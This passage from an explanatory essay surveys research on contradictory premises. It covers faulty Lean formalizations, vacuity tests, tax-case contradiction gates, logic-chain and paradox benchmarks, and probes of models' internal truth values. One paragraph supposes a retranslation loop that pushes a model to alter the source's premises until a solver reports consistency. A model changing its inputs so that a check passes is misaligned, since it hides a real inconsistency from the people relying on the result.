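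It is hard to say how common such cases are. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a formal proof of the fault. But the 398 include theorems with counterexamples and files with unsound axioms as well as contradictory hypotheses, and 199 axiom findings came from a single benchmark.

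These faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem easy to prove, but a false theorem with consistent hypotheses is impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty theorems, all unprovable as first written, and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected theorems and the other solved two.

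They also asked language models to compare Lean statements with the original problems. On 92 problems chosen because their errors were already known, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. Mistakes in formalization, the class that includes contradictory hypotheses, were among the hardest to find, with F1 scores of 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.15 for GPT-5.2.

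### Replacing the goal with an opaque statement

A subtler contradiction arose when Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, translated part of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard online reference, into Lean. One entry covers the zeros of the Fresnel integral *C*(*z*), the complex numbers where it equals zero. The entry lists the zeros with positive real and imaginary parts in order of absolute value and gives approximate formulas for them. The Lean theorem assumed a list of all such zeros with strictly increasing real parts.

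No list can include every zero and also order them by real part, smallest first. Far along such a list, the zeros approach the real axis, so their imaginary parts become as small as we like. Swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero, so some zeros have smaller real parts than any zero we put first. The list must include these zeros, but its ordering doesn't allow them to come after the first entry.

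Replacing "real part" with "absolute value" would match the source but wouldn't fix the theorem. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list can't contain both. The theorem also has to exclude one zero from each pair, for instance by requiring the real part to exceed the imaginary part. The source leaves this to the reader.

A language model and every other method that Mei and Douglas compared judged the faulty translation faithful, and the proof compiled. Someone reviewing the proof found the conflict between its hypotheses, which led Mei and Douglas to automate that part of the review. Their test keeps the proof but replaces the goal with VacQ, an opaque statement about which Lean has no information. If the proof still compiles, it doesn't depend on the goal and would prove anything, including a falsehood, so the hypotheses almost certainly conflict.

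The explosion derivation from the ward file (E1 to E6) would fail this test. It still works with VacQ in place of the Moon claim, because disjunction introduction at E4 can bring in any statement. The proof that Ben gets his medicine would pass, because (5) leads only to that conclusion.

Unlike Xin and colleagues' test, this one doesn't have to search for a new proof, but it needs a finished proof to start from. It also misses contradictory hypotheses if the proof uses the goal. For example, if a theorem has all five ward premises as hypotheses and "Ben gets his medicine" as its goal, the proof from (4) and (5) stops working when VacQ replaces the goal, so the test doesn't flag Ana's entries. The same happens if a proof splits a goal of the form "A and B" into its halves before deriving each from a contradiction, because VacQ has no halves and the altered proof fails at the split.

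Mei and Douglas planted impossible hypotheses in 20 theorems. Their mechanical checks for vacuous theorems caught none, probably because the altered theorems had no finished proofs. A language model that compared plain-English versions of the theorems with the source caught all 20, but planted contradictions may be easier to notice than the one about the Fresnel zeros. On three outside datasets, the mechanical checks flagged 26 statements labeled correct in the datasets. Experts found real defects in five and called the other 21 false alarms. Two of the datasets contain no proofs, however, so the checks there could only look for theorems that were suspiciously easy to prove.

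Mei and Douglas's full method combines these checks with language-model judges and numerical tests of formulas at sample points. Of the statements it accepted from their own library, 4.8% were incorrect, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because 76 of the 289 incorrect statements came from a log of errors that its mechanical checks had found. The method also flagged 45% of the correct statements.

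### Errors in the text and errors in the translation

A minimal conflicting set doesn't show whether the contradiction was in the text or was introduced by the translation. Suppose premise (3) had read "Ana has not been screened this week" and the translator had dropped "this week". The solver would get the same formulas and return the same results as for the real ward file, but the text would contain no contradiction. Someone therefore has to compare each formula in the set with its sentence. The main reason to make the set as small as possible is to reduce the number of sentences to check, which is three in Ana's case.

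A program can do part of this work by keeping formulas from the text separate from those the model adds. In the problem about Rockie, the text was consistent until the model added its assumption about kinds of animal, so that assumption was the first thing to remove. Removing the model's additions first can be a mistake, though, because true background knowledge can conflict with a text that is wrong.

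A loop that makes the model retranslate until the solver returns "sat" is riskier. It would push the model to change the ward premises, and no later check would reveal that the hospital's file was contradictory. The loop needs a way to end with the answer "the text is inconsistent".

Mei and Douglas had experts sort the flagged statements in three datasets by where the error came from. The counts cover errors of every kind, not only contradictions, in statements that the datasets treat as correct:

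| Dataset | Errors in translation | Errors in the source | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation (graduate problems) | 18 | 43 | 35 |
| ProofNet (undergraduate problems) | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| RLM25 (research projects) | 184 | 21 | 149 |

Most of the errors in the third dataset came from the translation, but most of those in the first came from the source, so the original text can also be wrong. The reference library had printed a chain of equations about theta functions that could not all be true, and its committee confirmed the misprint and corrected it.

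A source can also be wrong without being contradictory. In one problem from Beyond Compilation, a single constant *C* is supposed to give an error bound for every Taylor approximation of a certain class of functions. For the function *e*^*z* and the first-order approximation, the bound becomes |*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², which fails for every *C* when *z* is nonzero and close enough to zero. The Lean translation was faithful and its hypotheses were consistent, so a test for contradictions could not detect the false claim, and only the numerical check flagged it.

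### What a consistent translation can still get wrong

Translation errors can hide a contradiction as well as create one. Like the four-valued reasoner, a solver treats differently named predicates as unrelated. If the translator uses Screened(ana) for premise (2) and HadScreening(ana) for (3), the solver finds the premises consistent, and the program reports that Ana has been screened without showing that the premises conflict. Ganguly and colleagues saw their teacher model translate the same idea into different predicates.

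A translation can also be consistent but too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, solved number 124 in a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

Testing for consistency does not protect against the Curry sentence K either. A solver can satisfy K as a constraint, but only by making "the Moon is made of cheese" true. The premises therefore pass the test, and the program then reports that claim as true.

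If the solver times out on the premises alone but returns "unsat" when the program adds the denial of a claim, the claim may follow or the premises may conflict. The program should treat the claim as unresolved, as Ganguly and colleagues do. A longer time limit often helps, but no limit is always enough. For formulas built only from "not", "and", "or" and "if", like the ward premises, a solver can always finish in principle because there are finitely many cases to try. First-order logic adds "all" and "some", and no program can decide in every case whether first-order premises are consistent. Ganguly and colleagues point out that no program can decide whether two first-order formulas are equivalent. The two limits are related because formulas are equivalent exactly when the denial of their equivalence is inconsistent.

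A systematic proof search will eventually find a contradiction in inconsistent first-order premises, but it may run forever on consistent ones, so failing to derive "False" within a time limit doesn't prove that the premises are consistent. The best evidence of consistency is an example that satisfies all the premises, which a solver provides when it returns "sat" with an assignment. A person can look for such an example in Lean too. Anyone who had tried to write down one word and one period that met CombiBench's hypotheses would soon have noticed the zero. For the Fresnel theorem, the example would have to be an infinite list of zeros, and showing that the list was complete might be as much work as proving the theorem.

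## What language models do with contradictory premises

A program with a solver can test the ward file for contradictions before it answers anything. A language model that reads the file as plain text may or may not do the same, and only experiments can show which. There are three things to find out:

- Does the model notice that Ana's entries conflict?
- Does it give a definite answer about her screening anyway?
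- Does it accept conclusions that have nothing to do with the file, such as the claim about the Moon?

A model can notice a contradiction and still draw a conclusion from the contradictory premises. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, gave GPT-4o small sets of facts and rules to which they had added a contradictory fact. In a typical failure, the premises had the same form as Ana's entries: "A", "if A then B" and "not B". GPT-4o often pointed out the conflict but still concluded B, because A was true and implied B. A model may also decline to answer because it is unsure of its arithmetic, without having noticed any conflict. Final answers alone therefore don't show whether a model noticed a conflict.

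### A chain of rules with one link denied

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, the benchmark whose scoring rule came up in the first section, creates contradictions with chains of rules. With letters in place of the original nonsense words, a problem contains the fact "A holds", five rules running from "if A then B" to "if E then F", the statement "C is false", and at least one irrelevant rule. The model has to say whether F is true by replying "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

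The fact and the first two rules prove C, so the premises are inconsistent. As with Ana's entries, a reader has to draw a conclusion or two to see the conflict. Because the question is about F, the model can't find the conflict by comparing the question with the denied statement.

The test included sixteen open-weight models, seven of them instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them to answer requests directly. Six of these seven never gave the answer that counted as correct, and the seventh gave it once in 320 trials. They mostly followed the chain and replied "True". All seven got every problem right when the chain was consistent and 128 steps long, so following a chain was not itself the difficulty.

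The other nine models were reasoning-tuned, so they write out their reasoning before answering. They scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. These scores may not be due to the training alone, because the reasoning-tuned models could also write at least 6,144 tokens per reply, compared with only 128 for the instruction-tuned ones. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee a high score. Gemma 4 12B, which appears in both groups in slightly different versions, scored 0% with the short limit and 7.5% with the long one.

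The position of the denial also made a difference. These are the scores of six reasoning-tuned models, with 20 trials for each position:

| Model | "C is false" comes first | "C is false" comes last | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss:20b | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50% | 85% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
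| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |

Two larger reasoning-tuned models did better when the denial came first, so models do not always attend to whatever they read last.

### What the label "Indeterminate" measures

Only "Indeterminate" counted as correct, and the prompt's silence about conflicts makes the scores hard to interpret in two ways.

Some of the methods described earlier support the answer "True". F depends on the disputed C much as Ana's wristband depended on her screening. The Logic of Paradox with the conditional that permits modus ponens yields F, and so does the rule that accepts a conclusion when the premises contain an argument for it and none against it. The strict version of Rescher and Manor's method yields neither F nor its denial, which fits "Indeterminate" better. A clerk who was told "True" would also want to know that C is disputed.

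An answer of "Indeterminate" also does not prove that a model noticed the conflict. The model might accept "C is false", conclude that the chain breaks there, and find nothing else that shows whether F is true. It would get full marks even if it never worked out that the first two rules prove C. This reasoning could also explain why several models did better when the denial came last, where it looks like a correction of the earlier premises.

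The effect of position is harder to justify than the choice of label, because the order of the premises doesn't change what follows from them in any of the logics described earlier, and the prompt doesn't present later lines as corrections. But with only 20 trials per position, some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

### Benchmarks that disagree about the right answer

Bao and colleagues instead hold that deduction must stop when the premises conflict, and they count "False" as the correct answer to every question about a contradictory set. Applied to the ward file, this rule would make "False" the correct answer to whether Ben gets his medicine.

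GPT-4o answered "False" to 56.0% of 800 questions with an added contradiction, and Gemma-3-4B to 43.9%. Bao and colleagues interpret these answers as cases where the model stopped correctly. But a model that ignored the contradiction would also be marked correct on any question whose original answer was "False", so the figures may overstate how often either model stopped because of the contradiction.

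Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, used a less ambiguous test. They described the relative positions of imaginary places, for example that one lies five units east and two units north of the next, and made the descriptions contradictory. They prompted the models to output "INCONSISTENT" if they found a contradiction.

| Model | Contradictions reported |
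|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.95% |
| o1-mini | 91.32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.16% |
| GPT-4o | 15.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.47% |

A reply of "INCONSISTENT" is better evidence that a model noticed a contradiction than a reply of "Indeterminate", because it can hardly mean anything else. These replies also show that some models already reported contradictions very reliably in mid-2025 when the prompt gave them a word for it. A low score on the chain problems therefore doesn't show a limit on what language models can detect.

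The wording doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-4o had the same instruction as o4-mini and still missed most of the contradictions. Two of the distilled DeepSeek models were tested on both tasks and did worse with the explicit label. The Llama version fell from 72.5% on the chain problems to 31% here, and the Qwen version from 62.5% to 41%. Adding up distances is a different task from following rules, and it may be harder for small models.

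Lin and colleagues also could not measure false alarms in this test, because all 380 samples were contradictory. A model that always replied "INCONSISTENT" would have scored 100%. The samples may all be questions about a single contradictory map, since 20 places give 380 ordered pairs of different places.

GPT-4o's results show how hard it is to compare these percentages. It scored 15% on the maps and 56% on Bao and colleagues' questions. One version of it scored 100% on a pattern with potentially contradictory premises in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses generalisations that allow exceptions, like "birds fly". On the same pattern, GPT-4 Turbo scored below chance and the Claude models scored above 80%. Measuring the effect of the wording requires keeping the model and the premises the same and changing only the question.

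### Solving a tax case and checking it

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, started from 91 short descriptions of US federal tax cases, each with a known amount of tax due. They made 78 defective versions by removing a number that the calculation needs, such as the taxpayer's income. They made another 108 by inserting a sentence that contradicts the stated marital status, filing status or dependents. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately, but the inserted sentence says they file jointly.

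Six models first had to solve the cases. Given the statute and the facts, each had to return an amount, or "null" if the facts did not determine one. In a separate call, each model received the same material but only had to check it, labeling it "none" if nothing was wrong, "missing" if a required fact was absent, or "contradiction" if two facts conflicted.

| Model | Correct on sound cases | "Null" when a fact was missing | "Null" when facts conflicted | Conflicts flagged when checking | Sound cases flagged as contradictory |
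|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 64.5% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 27.4% | 14.8% | 75.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 92.3% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 85.0% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 4.4% |

The four most accurate models abstained on at most 15% of the contradictory cases when asked to solve them, but flagged 75% to 83% of the same cases when asked only to check the facts. When solving, they usually returned an amount within 10% of the correct answer to the case without the contradiction. GPT-5 mini, for example, computed $6,621 for Alice with or without the sentence about filing jointly. When it only had to check the facts, it labelled the case a contradiction and named both conflicting statements.

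Asking for the tax several times doesn't have the same effect. Sadowski and Chudziak ran each model three times and looked at how often its answers differed. For the four accurate models, these differences would have revealed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. But most of those models ran at settings meant to make their answers repeatable, so more varied sampling might catch more.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without step-by-step reasoning and got most of the sound cases wrong, so we can infer little from their amounts. Sadowski and Chudziak attribute Claude Sonnet's 43% abstention rate to general uncertainty, because its errors were about as large on contradictory cases as on sound ones. But it abstained on only 16.5% of the sound cases, which suggests that the inserted sentences made it more cautious.

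I think the difference between solving and checking is real, but its cause is less clear. The checking prompt names contradiction as a possible fault, whereas the solving prompt mentions only the possibility that the facts don't determine the amount. This hint may have helped the models more than the separate task did. Adding "or if the facts conflict" to the solving prompt would help separate the two explanations.

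The solving format also did not let models add a warning to the amount, and the experiment did not record their reasoning. A model could have noticed that Alice's filing status was in dispute, chosen one status and calculated the tax. The accurate models rarely abstained, but the results do not show how often they noticed the conflict while solving.

### An extra call that stops the answer

Sadowski and Chudziak's program runs the solving and checking calls in parallel. If the check returns "contradiction", the program replaces the solver's amount with "null". Otherwise, it keeps the solver's answer.

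With the gate, the six models abstained on 70–83% of the contradictory cases. The four accurate models still gave the original answer in 11–15% of contradictory cases, down from 63–76% without the gate. The gate lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points, and three models showed no measurable drop.

The program has to ignore the label "missing", because a gate that also acted on it would stop most of the good answers. When checking sound cases, the models chose that label 80% of the time, because the descriptions leave out details that a strict reader could ask for, such as age or blindness. The models are therefore bad at judging whether a tax case is complete, though fairly good at spotting two statements that contradict each other.

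Even a low rate of false alarms matters if contradictions are rare. Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 are contradictory. At GPT-5 mini's rates, the gate would catch about 8 of them and also stop about 54 of the 990 sound cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash might stop none of the sound cases, though its false-alarm rate of zero comes from only 91 sound cases. A firm that has a person review every stopped case may accept these false alarms, especially if the reviewer also sees which two statements the model marked as conflicting.

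Detection also varied greatly with the kind of contradiction. The four accurate models flagged 95% to 97% of the conflicts about filing status, 78% to 83% of those about marital status, and only 30% to 59% of those about dependents. In some of the dependents cases, the taxpayer has a child and the inserted sentence states that the taxpayer has no dependents. Both can be true, because a child counts as a dependent only if tests of age and support are met. Some of the apparent misses were correct readings of the law.

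These rates may not apply to the ward file. In most of the tax contradictions, two sentences directly contradict each other, but no two of Ana's entries do. The chain problems are closer to her case. Sadowski and Chudziak also kept only contradictions that affected the tax, so they had no question like the one about Ben, which should be answered despite a conflict elsewhere in the file. A gate could therefore score perfectly on their cases and still withhold the answer about Ben.

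None of these experiments settles how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* excludes closed models and leaves the effect of greater scale to later work. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) includes three GPT-5.6 models, but the prompt identifies two statements as apparently contradictory, and the models have to write an explanation that resolves the conflict. For Ana, such an explanation might be that the ward screened her after someone wrote entry (3). Producing one is a useful skill, but the test doesn't show whether the models would notice the contradiction unprompted. The near-zero scores of small instruction-tuned models can't be used to predict how much larger ones would perform, particularly since o4-mini did so well on the maps.

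### Conclusions that the premises never mention

None of these common benchmarks tests explosion, because their questions are all about the subject of the premises. The chain problems end with a question about the last link, the tax cases with one about the tax, and the maps with one about two places on the map. A model that answers confidently despite a conflict has usually ignored one premise and reasoned normally from the others, rather than inferring an unrelated claim from the contradiction.

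The closest experiment concerns disjunctive syllogism, the last step of the explosion derivation. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2024), in *RULEBREAKERS*, built 12,800 pairs of arguments like this one:

| | First argument | Second argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden. | Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Germany. |
| Premise | Anne is not in Sweden. | Anne is not in Germany. |
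| Conclusion | Anne is in Stockholm. | Anne is in Stockholm. |

The arguments have the same form, but Stockholm is in Sweden, so the premises of the first can't both be true. A model gets credit for a pair only if it rejects the first conclusion and accepts the second, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Chan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o. Most had mediocre accuracy and showed some tendency to apply the rule too rigidly.

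So language models sometimes carry out disjunctive syllogism on conflicting premises. But the premises already included Stockholm as one of the alternatives. To derive the claim about the Moon, a model would first have to add it as an alternative by disjunction introduction, and nothing in these arguments suggests that step.

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) includes two other steps that could lead to an arbitrary conclusion. One is disjunction introduction, for example from "you are obliged to tell the truth" to "you are obliged to tell the truth or lie". The other goes from "not A" to "if A then B". Given A as well, modus ponens would then prove any B. The study classes both steps as formally valid but intuitively unacceptable. Accepting each step separately wouldn't show that a model combines them when its premises conflict.

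An experimenter could easily test this directly by giving a model the ward file, asking about Ben, Ana and some unrelated statement, and then repeating the questions without premise (3). If the model accepted the unrelated statement only when the file was contradictory, that would be evidence of explosion. The answers about Ben would show whether the model had instead become too cautious. The chain problems would need only small changes to serve the same purpose. The experimenter could add a fact that triggers their irrelevant rules and ask what those rules prove.

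An absurd claim about the Moon would be a poor choice of unrelated statement, because a model may reject it without considering whether it follows from the premises. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) is about this confusion, and earlier work that Chan and colleagues review found that models tend to judge believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid. "Ben has a sister" would be a better test, since it isn't absurd and the file doesn't mention it. The experimenter should also ask whether "Ben does not have a sister" follows, in case the model tends to say yes regardless of the question.

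The wording of the question would matter here as well. If the question is whether we can learn from the file that Ben has a sister, the correct answer is no. If the question is whether "Ben has a sister" follows from the file in classical logic, the correct answer is yes, and a model that has learned the textbook rule might give that answer. This would show knowledge of logic and would not be a problem for the hospital, but a "yes" to the first question would be.

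The limited evidence about people suggests that they draw either no conclusions from a contradiction or only some, rather than every possible one. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which most participants did not draw conclusions like the one about Anne in Stockholm once they saw the conflict. In an EEG study of 30 people, *How do humans process contradictory cues*, participants learned that the letter A predicted a smooth shape and B a spiky one, and then sometimes saw both letters together. The wrong shape after a consistent cue produced a brain response associated with a failed prediction. This response did not appear after the contradictory cue, which suggests that the participants had predicted nothing. But 13 of them reported strategies for getting around the contradiction, such as attending to only one letter, and in this group the response returned when the shape went against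 their strategy. That resembles reasoning from a consistent subset of the premises. The evidence is indirect because the cues were letters rather than statements. A new letter also produced the response, although participants had learned no prediction from it, so the response may not track predictions as closely as this interpretation requires.

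## What language models do with statements about each other's truth

The tax cases and rule chains contained contradictions about ordinary facts, such as a taxpayer's filing status. Statements about truth can also conflict, either with each other or, like the liar sentence, with themselves. Others look paradoxical but have a solution, like the circle of three statements A, B and C described earlier. A model can therefore miss a real paradox or report one that isn't there.

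### Sentences about their own wording

Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, tested language models on sentences that describe their own form. One begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is", and the candidate endings are "is" and "sentence". "Sentence" is the penultimate word only until an ending is added, so the correct ending is "is". The evaluation set has 200 hand-written pairs like this. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two endings and, in a separate task, had the model judge completed sentences true or false. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only GPT-4 did consistently better, with scores in the 60% range, while people without special training scored 89% to 93%.

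Counting or locating words settles whether these sentences are true, so they are grounded and not paradoxical. The low scores also don't show that self-reference caused the difficulty, because most models did about as badly on control items in which one sentence described another. The self-referential versions did seem harder for GPT-4. The other models more likely scored low because models of early 2024 were bad at keeping track of words and letters.

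### Puzzles with exactly one solution

Puzzles about truth-tellers and liars come closer. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, introduced TruthQuest, a benchmark of 2,400 puzzles set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. One of them has three islanders:

- Greeny: Pinky is a knave.
- Bluey: I am a knight.
- Pinky: Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave.

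If Pinky were a knight, Greeny would be one too, but Greeny calls Pinky a knave. So Pinky is a knave, and Greeny, who told the truth, is a knight. Pinky's statement is false, but its first half, that Greeny is a knight, is true. Its second half is therefore false, so Bluey is a knight. Bluey's statement doesn't help, because a knight and a knave would both say it.

A model got credit for a puzzle only if it identified every islander. Llama 3 70B was the strongest of the six models tested. Given eight worked examples, it solved 60% of the three-person puzzles in one of the three puzzle sets, but only 20% of the six-person ones. Guessing would solve 13% and 2%, respectively. These scores were soon out of date. Xie, Huang and colleagues built similar puzzles for *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) and reported that OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of those with eight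 people and 67% of those with eighteen.

A perfect score on TruthQuest wouldn't show that a model recognises paradox, because Mondorf and Plank kept only puzzles with exactly one solution. A model can get full marks without ever considering whether a solution exists, and wrongly declaring a puzzle paradoxical earns the same zero as mixing up two islanders. The restriction excludes many possible puzzles. Xie and colleagues generated 100,000 random eight-person puzzles and estimated that only about 30% had a single solution, while the rest had several or none. A puzzle has no solution if, for example, an islander says "I am a knave."

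Bae also points out that all the puzzles are circular, so there are no non-circular ones to compare them with. Everyone on the island comments on someone there, so following the references from speaker to speaker eventually leads back to a speaker already visited.

A benchmark that contains only real paradoxes has the reverse weakness. According to Bae, *ParaSuite* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify and explain the contradictions in paradoxes. A model could do well at the identification part by labelling every statement that mentions truth a paradox.

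### One circle in three versions

Bae's own experiment, *Phantom Paradoxes*, mixes circular systems that have solutions with ones that don't. The prompt tells the model to use only "true" and "false" as truth values, to consider every way of assigning them that meets all the conditions, and to answer a question about one statement with one of four labels:

- TRUE, if at least one assignment fits and the statement is true in all that fit.
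- FALSE, if at least one assignment fits and the statement is false in all that fit.
- UNDERDETERMINED, if the assignments that fit disagree about the statement.
- INCONSISTENT, if no assignment fits.

These definitions leave much less room for dispute about the right answer than "Indeterminate" did in the chain benchmark.

The main test uses 56 circular systems, each with exactly one fitting assignment that working up from settled values never reaches. INCONSISTENT is therefore always wrong for them, and Bae calls that mistake a phantom paradox. Each system also has a "grounded twin" and a "constraint twin" with the same solution. For the circle of A, B and C, the three versions would look roughly like this:

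| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Circular | A: B is true. B: C is false. C: A is false and B is true. |
| Grounded twin | A: B is true. B: C is false. C: "True" is false and "true" is true. |
| Constraint twin | Not A, or B. Not B, or A. B or C. Not B, or not C. Not C, or not A. Not C, or B. Not B, or A, or C. |

If the question is about A, the answer is TRUE in every version. In the grounded twin, constants taken from the solution replace the references that make the statements circular. C is plainly false, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The constraint twin keeps the logic of the circular statements but doesn't mention truth. For example, its first two conditions together require A and B to have the same value. This twin is longer than the original, and the reader has to find the solution by trying out values.

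Bae also wanted to rule out unfamiliar wording as an explanation, since language models make more mistakes on improbable text. For each circular system, a program looked for a grounded control to which the model assigned about the same probability. This third comparison added little. Every model already assigned each circular system a higher probability per token than its grounded twin, and in 159 of the 171 matches, the program picked the grounded twin itself.

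### Real and phantom paradoxes in four models

Bae tested four open-weight models. These are their answers on the 56 main systems and their twins:

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded | "Inconsistent": constraint | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded | Correct: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
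| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

On average, the models answered INCONSISTENT 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for grounded twins (95% interval 25.9 to 36.2), 36.4 points more often than for constraint twins, and 37.1 points more often than for the controls matched for probability. The word "true" didn't cause the gap between circular systems and grounded twins, which was 29.9 points in the original wording and 32.1 points when Bae rewrote the statements as registers that are on or off.

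The gap varied widely between models, from 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for the larger Llama to 11.6 for both the smaller Llama and Qwen. The smaller Llama's gap was small because it also called almost half of the grounded twins inconsistent, so circularity was only part of its trouble, and the gap could be due to chance. Qwen's was small because it seldom called anything inconsistent. Size doesn't explain these differences, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama reported far more phantom paradoxes than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen. Qwen reasons at length before answering, which may have let it try out values, but four models are too few to tell.

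The bank also has 36 circular systems that no assignment of truth values satisfies. The models called 64% of these inconsistent, but they also called 43% of the solvable circular systems inconsistent, so their verdicts were only weakly informative. Because there were three times as many solvable systems as unsolvable ones, about two thirds of the systems they called inconsistent had solutions.

Bae examined which kind of circularity the models responded to. One procedure is to guess a truth value for every statement, re-evaluate them all at once, and repeat. For 15 of the 56 systems, this reaches the solution from every starting guess, even though Kripke's rounds, which start from "unknown", settle nothing. The models reported inconsistency slightly less often for these 15 than for the other 41, though three models still reported it far more often for the 15 than for the grounded twins. This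 fits the idea that models react to truth values they can't build up from "unknown", but Bae made the comparison only after seeing the results, so it is a suggestion to test later.

### Liars, truth-tellers and sentences that say "both"

The circular systems are both self-referential and ungrounded, so they can't be used to separate the two properties. A smaller set of ordinary English sentences, in 16 groups by wording, is meant to separate them. It compares grounded and ungrounded sentences that all refer to their own truth. One ungrounded example is "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." It can't be true, but it can consistently be false, so the correct label is FALSE. If its second half were "two and two make five", the sentence would still refer to itself but would be grounded, because that half is false whatever the sentence's own truth value is.

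The models answered INCONSISTENT 23.4 percentage points more often for ungrounded sentences than for grounded ones. The difference was 37.5 points for false sentences but only 9.4 for true sentences, and the difference for true sentences came entirely from the smaller Llama. Gemma also wrongly called all eight grounded false sentences inconsistent, while the larger Llama did so for six and the smaller Llama for five.

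Qwen's answers suggest a simpler explanation for some of the errors. It correctly labelled every liar sentence INCONSISTENT and every truth-teller ("this sentence is true") UNDERDETERMINED. It also answered all the grounded sentences and the true ungrounded ones correctly, but it called all eight false ungrounded sentences inconsistent. Those sentences say "both" and claim a contradiction, which makes them false, whereas INCONSISTENT was reserved for cases where neither truth value works. Qwen seems to have confused the two, which is a different mistake from giving up on a sentence because it is circular. Bae acknowledges this overlap and treats the English sentences only as supporting evidence.

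### Reading a truth value inside the model

Bae also looked for the answer inside the models before they had written anything. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Earlier researchers had found that these numbers often differ systematically between true and false statements. Bae measured that difference as follows:

1. Give the model 64 true and 64 false statements of arithmetic, and record the numbers at each layer.
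2. Subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The result is a "truth direction" for that layer.
3. Keep only the layers where the direction reliably separates true from false arithmetic that had no part in fitting it.
4. Read the model's state at the last token of the question about a circular system or a twin, and see how far it leans towards "true" or "false".

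The state leaned towards the correct answer more for grounded twins than for circular systems, by 0.31 standard deviations. This difference isn't large, but it appeared in all four models. For grounded twins, an item whose answer is TRUE scored higher than one whose answer is FALSE 69% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. For circular systems, the figure was 44% to 51%, so the direction contained essentially no information about the answers to those systems.

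This supports only the claim that, at the end of the question, the models had a partial answer for grounded twins in a form this method can detect, and no such answer for circular systems. It doesn't show that they couldn't solve the circular systems, since Qwen went on to solve 64% of them and must have worked out many of the answers while writing. A model might also represent the value in a form that arithmetic statements don't reveal. Bae didn't alter the internal states to see whether the verdicts changed.

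Three of Bae's predictions failed, including the prediction that constraint twins would look like grounded twins inside the model. They looked like circular systems instead, with readings near chance (52% to 60%), but drew far fewer INCONSISTENT answers. An unreadable value therefore can't be enough to produce a phantom paradox. Bae concludes that a phantom paradox requires both statements about truth and a value that the model hasn't settled. Of the three versions, only the circular one has both. This explanation fits the averages, but Bae proposed it after the simpler prediction failed, so it needs a new test.

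The other two failed predictions concerned how the models process circular systems. Bae had expected the models to keep revising their internal state in the late layers and to spread their attention more widely over the text. Late revision didn't differ between circular systems and their grounded twins, and attention was spread very slightly less widely on the circular ones. These results show no sign that the models go around the circle repeatedly.

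The internal measurements can't yet serve as a warning either. In Gemma, they leaned more towards the right answer for the circular systems it called inconsistent than for the others. Bae also trained a classifier to pick the circular member of each pair from 15 internal measurements. When trained on three models and tested on the fourth, it was nearly perfect on the larger Llama and on Qwen, but it got most pairs wrong on the smaller Llama and nearly all of them wrong on Gemma.

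### Rewriting the circle as constraints

Since constraint twins drew so few false reports of contradiction, one might rewrite every set of mutually referring statements that way before showing it to a model. The rewriting has a high price:

| | Circular wording | Constraint wording |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of contradiction, 56 systems with one solution | 45% | 9% |
| Correct answers, the same 56 systems | 32% | 18% |
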